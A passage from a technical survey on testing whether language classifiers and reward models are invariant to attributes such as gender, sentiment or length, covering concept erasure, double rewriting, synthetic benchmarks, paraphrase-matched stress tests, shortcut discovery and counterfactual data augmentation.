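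Gat and colleagues prove that methods using only the observed texts, outputs and attribute values cannot guarantee the correct ranking of two effects. A hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing any of the data these methods use.

### Changing the model instead of the text

Concept erasure edits the model's internal representation instead of the text. A neural network converts the review into a vector before it makes a prediction, and erasure removes information about the concept from that vector. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE, a later method, uses a projection computed in one step to remove all the information a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, while changing the vector as little as possible. In both cases, the estimated effect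 is the change in the model's output after erasure.

Erasure estimates a narrower effect than the CaCE. Erasing the service from a review approximates a version that doesn't mention the service, but not one in which the service was good. An attribute such as a patient's gender may have no natural "absent" value. A network can also use information that no linear classifier detects, so its output could still depend on the concept after erasure.

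CausaLM, which Abraham and colleagues also compared, trains a new version of the language model to forget the concept while retaining another concept that might confound it. INLP and matching tied at predicting the direction of effects on CEBaB, and CausaLM did worse. Abraham and colleagues suggest that staying close to the original model helps, since CausaLM's estimates come partly from a different model.

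The S-Learner, a method from statistics, can also predict a classifier's output directly, using a regression on the labels of the four aspects. The estimated effect of service is the change in this prediction when the service label changes. Because the regression uses only the labels, it gives the same estimate for every review with the same four labels, even if the classifier responds differently to their wording.

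Wu and colleagues developed this idea into causal proxy models, neural networks trained to imitate what the explained model would output on a counterfactual input. Gat and colleagues describe them as effective but object that each explained model needs its own proxy. In a test of invariance, a proxy that has failed to learn how the original model responds to a concept will also make the original look invariant, because it will predict no change.

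### Rewriting twice

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only one attribute. They were studying reward models, which tend to give lower scores to text with typos. A rewrite may therefore outscore the original because of the new attribute or the corrected spelling. With these corrections, ε in the condition above no longer averages zero.

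They solve this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the attribute's original value, then comparing the two rewrites. GPT-4o wrote both, so both have corrected spelling.

Let R(y) be the reward for a reply y to a given prompt, and let Re(y, z) be a rewrite of y in which the attribute has the value z. For a reply that has the attribute (z = 1), the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

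For a reply that lacks it (z = 0), the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The mean of δ over all replies estimates CaCE(0 → 1). The mean over only the replies that have the attribute, or only those that lack it, estimates the effect on that group. The two group effects can differ, because making a helpful reply unhelpful may lower the reward more than making an unhelpful one helpful would raise it.

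Reber and colleagues tested the method with an attribute that should have almost no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The rewards they published for two of the reviews illustrate the result.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
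|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Mean of the two | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the first review's reward by two points, but the typos cause this difference. Across the whole dataset, the one-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of misspelt words rose, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

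Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n replies, under two main assumptions:

- The unintended features of a rewrite, such as its spelling and formatting, come from the same distribution whichever way the attribute is changed.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, one for the unintended features and one for everything else, so that a typo costs as much in a cheerful reply as in a gloomy one.

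The first assumption also means that a second rewrite must not add to the changes made by the first. If GPT-4o polished the text more each time, δ would be too high for replies that have the attribute and too low for the others. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors could cancel in the overall mean, but both group means would still be wrong.

Some changes inherently depend on the direction of the rewrite. One reply in the published samples lists what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do, and GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The method attributes the difference of 0.07 to sentiment, but the reward may have fallen because the negative version made a false statement. Rewriting twice can't correct this, because only the negative version contains the falsehood.

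Attributes can also be undefined for some texts. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten to include the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging rewrite quality is subjective.

For the reward models they examined, comparing the average rewards of replies with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long replies may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to reduce this preference in an earlier model. The researchers estimate that it improved on the earlier model less than it had seemed to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

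The true effects for these models are unknown, so the evidence for the new figures comes from the controlled tests. In one, Reber and colleagues increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment in a set of about 9,000 film reviews. The effect of length on a sentiment classifier should not depend on this correlation. The estimate from the simple comparison changed a great deal, the one-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the two-rewrite estimate stayed constant.

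### A benchmark with known equations

Human edits are guesses about what a customer would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (January 2026) wrote causal models and replaced these edits with synthetic texts generated from the models. Their three datasets are used to predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and applicant quality from job applicants' personal statements.

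In the job data, an equation sets each applicant's level of education:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise),

with the result limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Each attribute has a numerical code, such as 0 for female and 1 for male. Take a woman whose codes for race and age add up to 2 and whose noise is 0.5. The sum is 1.3, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male while keeping the noise gives 1.7, which rounds to a master's degree. The new education level then enters the equations for work experience, certificates and the rest. Toker and colleagues do not present these equations as facts about the world.

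GPT-4o writes a text from the values, a persona with details such as the applicant's motives, and a template based on a real personal statement. The researchers treat the persona and template as noise and keep them fixed. They set the temperature to zero, so GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next token and the same inputs give the same text.

Each original therefore has exactly one counterfactual, and the expectation in the ICaCE reduces to the model's output on that text. The reference is exact only for these equations and this way of writing the texts. When one applicant's socioeconomic status changed from low to medium, for instance, GPT-4o also added a sentence about opportunities to lead teams. By the benchmark's definition, any effect of that sentence is an effect of socioeconomic status, so the reference includes the kind of incidental change that Reber and colleagues try to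 cancel. Human readers could find only 84.7% of the values in the job statements, compared with all of them in the medical posts, so GPT-4o also left some values out.

Toker and colleagues compared estimators on five models, three fine-tuned on the data and two used without fine-tuning. They report an error distance like CEBaB's and an order-faithfulness score. To compute the score, they take two changes to the same text and check, for each class, whether the change with the larger estimated increase in probability also has the larger increase in the reference.

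| Estimator | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals generated by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On CEBaB the order was reversed, and generated counterfactuals beat every form of matching. When each method used one match, an encoder fine-tuned on star ratings did no better than random matching.

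Toker and colleagues could apply LEACE only to the medical data, where a symptom can be absent, and only to the three fine-tuned models. LEACE's error was 0.65 and its order-faithfulness was 0.46. On the same data and models, generated counterfactuals averaged an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, while fine-tuned matching averaged 0.29 and 0.79.

### Why did generated counterfactuals do worse?

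Toker and colleagues think CEBaB favours language models because these models edit text the way people do. CEBaB's workers changed a short review as little as possible, and a language model given the same task will often make nearly the same changes. LIBERTy's references follow equations that the rewriting model was never shown, whereas matched texts come from those same equations.

In an earlier experiment, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 create reference counterfactuals by editing tweets to sound as if someone of a different age, gender or occupation had written them. ChatGPT's edits again beat the trained matching encoder, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59. Edits seem to do well whenever the references are also edits, whether a person or a machine made those references.

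It is less clear what the edits get wrong on LIBERTy. If the problem is that they miss knock-on effects, for example by changing an applicant's gender but not the degree, generated counterfactuals should do best where concepts have few effects on one another. But they did worst on the medical data, with an error of 0.67, even though five of the seven symptoms there affect no other symptom. The error was 0.47 on the interviews with nurses, where five of the seven concepts affect others. The fine-tuned models alone show the same pattern, with errors of 0.59 and 0.43.

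More causal information in the prompt did not help much either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job data. The highest-scoring prompt listed all the concepts and mentioned that some might need adjusting, without saying which. The prompt that identified both confounders and mediators came third in their table of scores, although they describe it as the best. The differences were small, so choosing another prompt would not have changed the overall ranking.

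Another possible explanation is that the references change more of the wording than the edits do. An edit leaves most of the original sentences alone, but GPT-4o writes each reference from scratch and rephrases much of it. In one pair of medical posts, removing a slight weakness from the list of symptoms also changed sentences about the patient's work and birdwatching. If a classifier reacts to such rephrasing, a careful edit won't reproduce that reaction and will be counted as wrong. This would agree with Toker and colleagues' general point that edits don't follow the process that produced the data, but the reference's incidental changes would be as much at fault as the edits.

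Matching also had some advantages in the comparison. Each matching estimate averaged three texts, and averaging had improved every method on CEBaB. The best encoder was a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label, as was one of the five explained models. Matching with this encoder had an error of only 0.16 when explaining that model, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o. The reversal still holds for GPT-4o, since generated counterfactuals had an error of 0.58, but the next-best matching method was close behind at 0.52. An evaluator who wants to explain a model unlike the encoder should expect an error nearer 0.48 than 0.34.

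In an invariance test, matching texts with a fine-tuned encoder may make the attribute's effect look smaller than it is. The encoder represents texts as similar if they lead to similar labels, so the closest match may be a text that the classifier scores much like the original.

### What a small average effect leaves open

Let D = f(X(z′)) − f(X(z)) be the change in a model's output for one text. The CaCE is the mean of D, while invariance requires E[D²] = 0. Since

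E[D²] = (E[D])² + Var(D),

an average effect of zero settles only the first term.

Reber and colleagues' samples include eight randomly chosen replies for which they estimated the effect of length on the reward. The effect given by their formula, δ, is positive for five replies and negative for three. Its mean is 0.002, but its mean absolute value is 0.007. The reward model may well score the longer version higher for some replies and the shorter version higher for others.

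The eight values don't prove this, because each δ also contains accidental differences between two rewrites, which cancel in the mean but not in a single reply. Comparing the values with the changes that ordinary paraphrases cause would help separate the attribute's effect from these differences. The method is therefore suited to estimating an average effect, but it can't confirm or rule out invariance for an individual text.

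A large average effect can refute invariance, as can a gap between two groups' prediction rates when nothing confounds the comparison. If a classifier outputs 0 or 1, a true CaCE of 0.03 means at least 3% of its predictions flip when the attribute changes.

With exact counterfactuals, an evaluator can keep opposite effects from cancelling by taking the absolute value of each effect. Toker and colleagues' sensitivity score sums the absolute changes in all class probabilities for each text, then averages the sums over texts. GPT-4o scored 0.208 for gender and 0.417 for race on the job statements. Half the score is the average probability that moves between classes, so changing an applicant's race moved about 21 percentage points of probability on average.

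Toker and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic attributes than fine-tuned models, probably because of deliberate training. This holds for gender in the job data, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models, at 0.724.

These scores measure total effects. In the job data, changing the gender can also change the applicant's degree, and a model that uses only qualifications would then change its prediction. Such a model violates counterfactual invariance under this causal graph, because X(z) includes everything that the attribute affects. Whether its predictions are unfair to applicants depends on whether an employer should consider the degree.

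## What does a stress test measure?

A stress test measures whether a model's output changes when we edit the input in a way that should not matter. The test requires no causal graph, but its result can be hard to interpret because some models change their answers after almost any edit.

### Building the tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software as a black box. Its users list the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or recognising names, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a certain direction, or at least not in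 the opposite one. For instance, adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions with one another, so they work on unlabelled text.

Templates make the tests easy to produce. A user writes a sentence with slots for a negation, a verb and a thing, and the software fills the slots with every combination of words from three lists. Ten negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 2,000 sentences.

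Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. They warn that this shows only that the classifiers are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they are fair.

A classifier that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so an evaluator also needs edits that should change the answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits of this kind to examples from the test sets of ten datasets. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right.

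BERT labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. Its contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 77.8%. The two versions have opposite labels, so a model that gets only one right has given both the same label. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. The researchers note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal that a model is wrong near a particular text, but they can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby text.

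### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Accuracy on held-out data does not predict how a model will do on these tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models for images, medical records and text several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models were about equally accurate but behaved differently under stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many equally accurate models. Nothing in such a procedure favours the models that have learned the intended rule.

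A stress test result applies to one trained model, so a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI sentence pairs with three different seeds. Accuracy on pairs similar to the training data averaged 84.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On the HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, accuracy averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

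### Every edit also changes the wording

Researchers test language models by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers. *Compared to What?* applies this test to 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after excluding those where gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the gendered terms changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question, while keeping the patient's gender the same, changed 14.1%, so the first result alone is not clear evidence of gender bias.

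A gender swap can make a patient in a prompt female by stating her sex, changing the pronouns or changing the name, and a model may respond differently to each version. To speak of "the effect of gender", we have to assume that every version has the same effect. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance.

CheckList's results already contained a rough version of the comparison with paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of airline tweets on which each sentiment classifier failed, meaning that the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

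| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace neutral words, such as "the" | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

Google's failure rate was 20.8% for place names and 16.2% for neutral words, so its problem with place names seems less serious than the first figure alone suggests. In all five classifiers, changing a person's name caused fewer failures than replacing neutral words. These comparisons are rough because the edits may change different numbers of words.

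### A paraphrase of the same size

The flip rate depends on how many words an edit changes. *Compared to What?* reports that the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another when paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%. A gender swap that changes 2% of a prompt would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that changes 40%.

They therefore match each paraphrase to the edit it will be compared with. They measure the fraction of tokens that the edit changes, then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same fraction, to within half a percentage point. They allow up to 50 attempts and, if none succeeds, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

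One patient's message contains 58 tokens and gives the sex only in "28F", so a gender swap changes one token. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

Flip rates miss changes that don't alter the final answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes". The researchers therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

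JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ_k P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)).

P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit. The JSD is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 it is about 0.02. Each prompt then gives one difference,

Δ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase),

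and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the researchers resample the prompts many times to see how much the difference in flip rates varies.

One check of the method used questions with obvious answers. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender flipped their answers at a rate at least 84 percentage points higher than paraphrasing did. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the same question.

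On MedQA, the gap between 14.9% and 14.1% was not significant (p = 0.27). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the flip rate could plausibly be up to about 3 points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. A 70-billion-parameter model flipped 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference of about 13 questions (p = 0.04). The smaller model could have a gender effect of the same size that the test missed.

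### Which published effects survive?

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how language models and clinicians respond to edited medical cases. *Compared to What?* re-examines MedPerturb's conclusion that changes in gender and style affect the models more than the clinicians. The reanalysis uses 100 cases, two Llama 3.1 models and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations and "really".

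With five measures of change, this makes 120 tests against matched paraphrases. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language with the smaller model. These five reflect two effects, one on the question about managing at home and one on the question about visiting a clinic, each significant on more than one measure. For the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with its matched paraphrases. Some of these paraphrases changed fewer tokens than intended, which may slightly exaggerate the difference.

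Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question, and neither exceeded a simpler baseline that added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." With 100 cases and a strict correction, the test had little power to detect an effect of a few percentage points. The researchers therefore interpret these results as a failure to distinguish gender edits from paraphrases, not as proof that gender has no effect.

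They also repeated Q-Pain, an earlier study of pain treatment, with the old model GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but in four of those five, a matched paraphrase also changed the model's output significantly. This casts doubt on the racial explanation but doesn't refute it, because the two effects were tested separately rather than compared with each other.

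### The direction of the change

Flip rates and divergences measure how much a model's outputs change, but not in which direction. Suppose that a paraphrase flips the advice for ten patients in a hundred, five from staying home to visiting the clinic and five the other way, and that changing the patients from male to female also flips ten, but all from visiting the clinic to staying home. The flip rates are equal, even though only the gender swap puts one group at a disadvantage.

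This limits what we can conclude from the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Changing the person described from a white man to a Black man raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from a matched paraphrase, but those tests used only measures that ignore the direction of a shift. If paraphrases moved individual answers just as far but in both directions, their average shift would be near zero, and the shift of 1.00 would still need an explanation. Comparing the average signed shifts for demographic changes and paraphrases would help to settle this.

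The researchers do use direction on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered terms and asked again. Their regression is

y_swapped − y_baseline = β·d + error,

where y is the log-odds of "professor", the baseline is a matched paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β is the average shift, with its sign reversed for swaps to male. It was about −0.5 for both models, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit.

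The shift was far too consistent to be chance, yet the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. An evaluator who looked only at flips might have dismissed a real bias, although it had little effect on this particular choice.

The direction of a model's errors can sometimes reveal bias without a paraphrase baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. General sensitivity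 to wording would not produce errors that follow occupational stereotypes.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Counterfactual invariance rules out any change in the output, whatever the cause. If changing "28F" to "28M" flips a deterministic model's advice, the model violates invariance to that swap, even if changing "somewhat" to "fairly" would also have flipped the advice. The paraphrase baseline addresses attribution, which is whether gender in particular caused the change.

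For models that sample their answers, we have to compare distributions instead. On the MedPerturb cases, the researchers behind *Compared to What?* drew ten answers from each prompt and tested whether an edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. It did so in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of these 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, although the two tests also differ in other ways. The gender swap on the larger Llama model shows how the answers can diverge:

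| What the evaluator wants to know | Comparison | Result for the gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change the answers at all? | Repeated samples from the original prompt | Yes, on two of three questions |
| Does it change them more than rewording does? | A matched paraphrase | No difference detected |
| Does it push them in one direction? | Signed changes in log-odds | Not reported |

The larger Llama model is therefore not invariant to the gender swap, but there is no evidence that it is especially sensitive to gender. If a model reacts to any rewording, training it to ignore gender may do little to stabilize its answers, and a developer would do better to make them more stable in general.

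Attribution tests also become easier to pass as a model becomes less stable. On MedQA, the smaller model flipped twice as many answers as the larger one after a gender swap, but only the larger model showed a significant gender effect, because its paraphrase baseline was much lower. An evaluator should therefore report both the raw flip rate and its excess over the baseline.

The choice of baseline matters too. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the medical meaning, answers will change for good reason, making the gender effect harder to detect. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the text twice to try to cancel the incidental changes within each pair.

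### Shortcuts that nobody listed

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right edit. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step with UNMASK, published in August 2026. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. One pattern in MNLI is that the two sentences share more than two words.

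GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. UNMASK repaired faulty code and merged duplicates, which left 172. It tested each pattern for an association with a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the model using it. To test whether the model does, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label without being told the expected one. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

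BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, exploited six. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT's change after removal (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
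| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| A word such as "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is true in general, but the row is weak evidence for it, because the drop of 7.4 points is about as large as the drops for other contradiction patterns, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

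The positive results have a different weakness, since UNMASK does not compare its edits with paraphrases that leave the pattern in place. The examples come from the training data and already have the associated label, so a classifier will usually give that label a high probability, which rewording can lower much more easily than raise. Some edits also changed the meaning, and a good classifier should respond to such changes. A human reviewer judged that five of 50 edited sentence pairs no longer clearly had their original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely".

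Two results suggest these problems don't explain everything. The same edits had little effect on RoBERTa for three of the patterns that BERT exploited. On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK removed words such as "terrible" while keeping the sentiment the same. BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 sentiment patterns tested counted as exploited.

In online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK found ten patterns, and both classifiers relied on all ten. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, although UNMASK was not set up to look for these. It did not find the terms for men and women. Removing the patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points, but the edits often removed several patterns at once, so these figures overstate the effect of each one. The largest drop came from removing insults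 such as "idiot", and people may disagree about whether a toxicity classifier should ignore those.

Using the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's final layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing identity group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its safety questions, the replies people preferred were much more likely to contain an apology. In its questions about staying on topic, replies of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. They did not test any reward models, so the results show patterns that a model could learn from the data but not whether any model has learned them.

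UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written in one line of code. It could find that a sentiment classifier gives lower scores to reviews containing the word "Mexican", but not that the classifier gives lower scores to a writing style that no simple rule can detect.

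## Does training on counterfactual examples make a classifier invariant?

Counterfactual data augmentation is an obvious remedy for a classifier that relies on the wrong part of a text. The developer edits some of the training texts and trains on the originals and the edits together. This can make the classifier give the same prediction for each original and its edit in the training set, but the effect on other texts depends on what the edits changed.

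### Changing the label or changing the attribute

The favourable review "The Mexican food was wonderful" can be edited in two ways. Changing only the opinion gives "The Mexican food was awful", which is labelled unfavourable. Changing only the cuisine gives "The Indian food was wonderful", which is still favourable. In causal terms, Feder and colleagues describe the first edit as approximating the text under a different label, X(Y = y′), and the second as approximating it under a different attribute, X(Z = z′).

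After a label edit, "Mexican" appears in one favourable review and one unfavourable one. If editors do this for every review, the cuisine alone no longer predicts the opinion, but a classifier can still use it together with other words. If "spicy" is usually praise for Mexican food and a complaint about Polish food, the most accurate classifier will treat "spicy" differently for the two cuisines.

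Attribute edits address invariance directly. Both texts in a pair have the same label, so a classifier that gets every training text right must make the same prediction for both. Some methods also penalise any difference between the classifier's scores for the two texts. But the best-known experiments used label edits, so they provide only indirect evidence about invariance.

### Reviews rewritten by hand

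For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to edit 2,500 IMDb film reviews. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives, some added sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The researchers inspected every edit and ended up with one edited version each of 2,440 reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

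They compared several classifiers, including BERT and a linear support vector machine (SVM) that uses word frequencies. The table shows the percentage of test reviews each classified correctly.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both of these sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
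| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained only on the originals did no better than guessing on the edits, and training on eleven times as many originals raised its accuracy only to 60.9%. It had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appear equally often with each label and lose their influence on the classifier.

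The edited test reviews were produced in the same way as the edited training reviews. BERT could learn to tell originals from edits with 77.3% accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the way crowdworkers edit. Tests on other sources avoid this problem. After training on both original and edited reviews, BERT classified 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on the same total number of reviews, all originals. It also gained about four points on Twitter posts and on Yelp reviews. None of these tests changed a film's genre while keeping the opinion, so they do not provide a flip rate.

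The workers also edited 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. They changed the first sentence to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the second sentence, which made four edited pairs for every original. After quality checks, 1,666 originals and their edits remained for training. The same second sentence now appeared with all three labels. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 60.2% of unedited pairs right after training on 8,300 unedited pairs, but 44.0% after training on a mix of originals and edits of the same total size.

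### Why editing might remove a shortcut

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these results with a linear model. A hidden factor U affects both a valid feature x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂, while the label y depends only on x₁. In the simplest case,

x₁ = U + noise, x₂ = U + noise, y = x₁ + noise,

where U and all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Linear regression then gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. But if the model observes x₁ with a measurement error of variance v, the weights become

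w₁ = 3/(3 + 2v), w₂ = v/(3 + 2v).

With v = 1, these are 0.6 and 0.2. The irrelevant feature gets some weight because it carries information about U, which helps compensate for the error in x₁. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect to measurement error. When editors set x₁ themselves, they break its link with U, so the weight on x₂ returns to zero even if the error remains. If the label causes the text instead, x₂ can get weight even without measurement error, and a label edit acts as an intervention on y.

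They tested this account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words correspond to x₁, replacing them should reduce accuracy most on new kinds of text. Replacing all of them lowered an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews by 28.7 percentage points, while replacing all the other words raised it by 1.5 points. BERT's accuracy fell by 31.4 and 13.6 points, respectively. The edited words therefore mattered more to both models, but only the SVM benefited from noise in the rest of the text. They call their analysis speculative because real text does not divide neatly into two features.

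### Ordinary data can do as well

The benefits did not extend to SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 original pairs alone, those originals plus their edits (8,300 pairs in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested the models on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

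The model trained with edits did worse than either of the others on one challenge set, which appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence. This addition doesn't change the correct label.

Minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so they add less variety than new examples do. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. They see no obvious value in paying crowdworkers to edit examples for training data if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one.

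### When editors change only one of two valid features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such failures to the narrow range of edits. Suppose the first sentence describes a woman with two children who are eating pizza, and the second states that two children are eating. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. If editors always change the verb, the classifier may learn to ignore the numbers.

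A small version of their linear model shows how this happens. Let y be 1 if the second sentence follows from the first and −1 if it contradicts it. Let x₁ measure how well the verbs agree and x₂ how well the numbers agree:

x₁ = y + e₁, x₂ = y + e₂,

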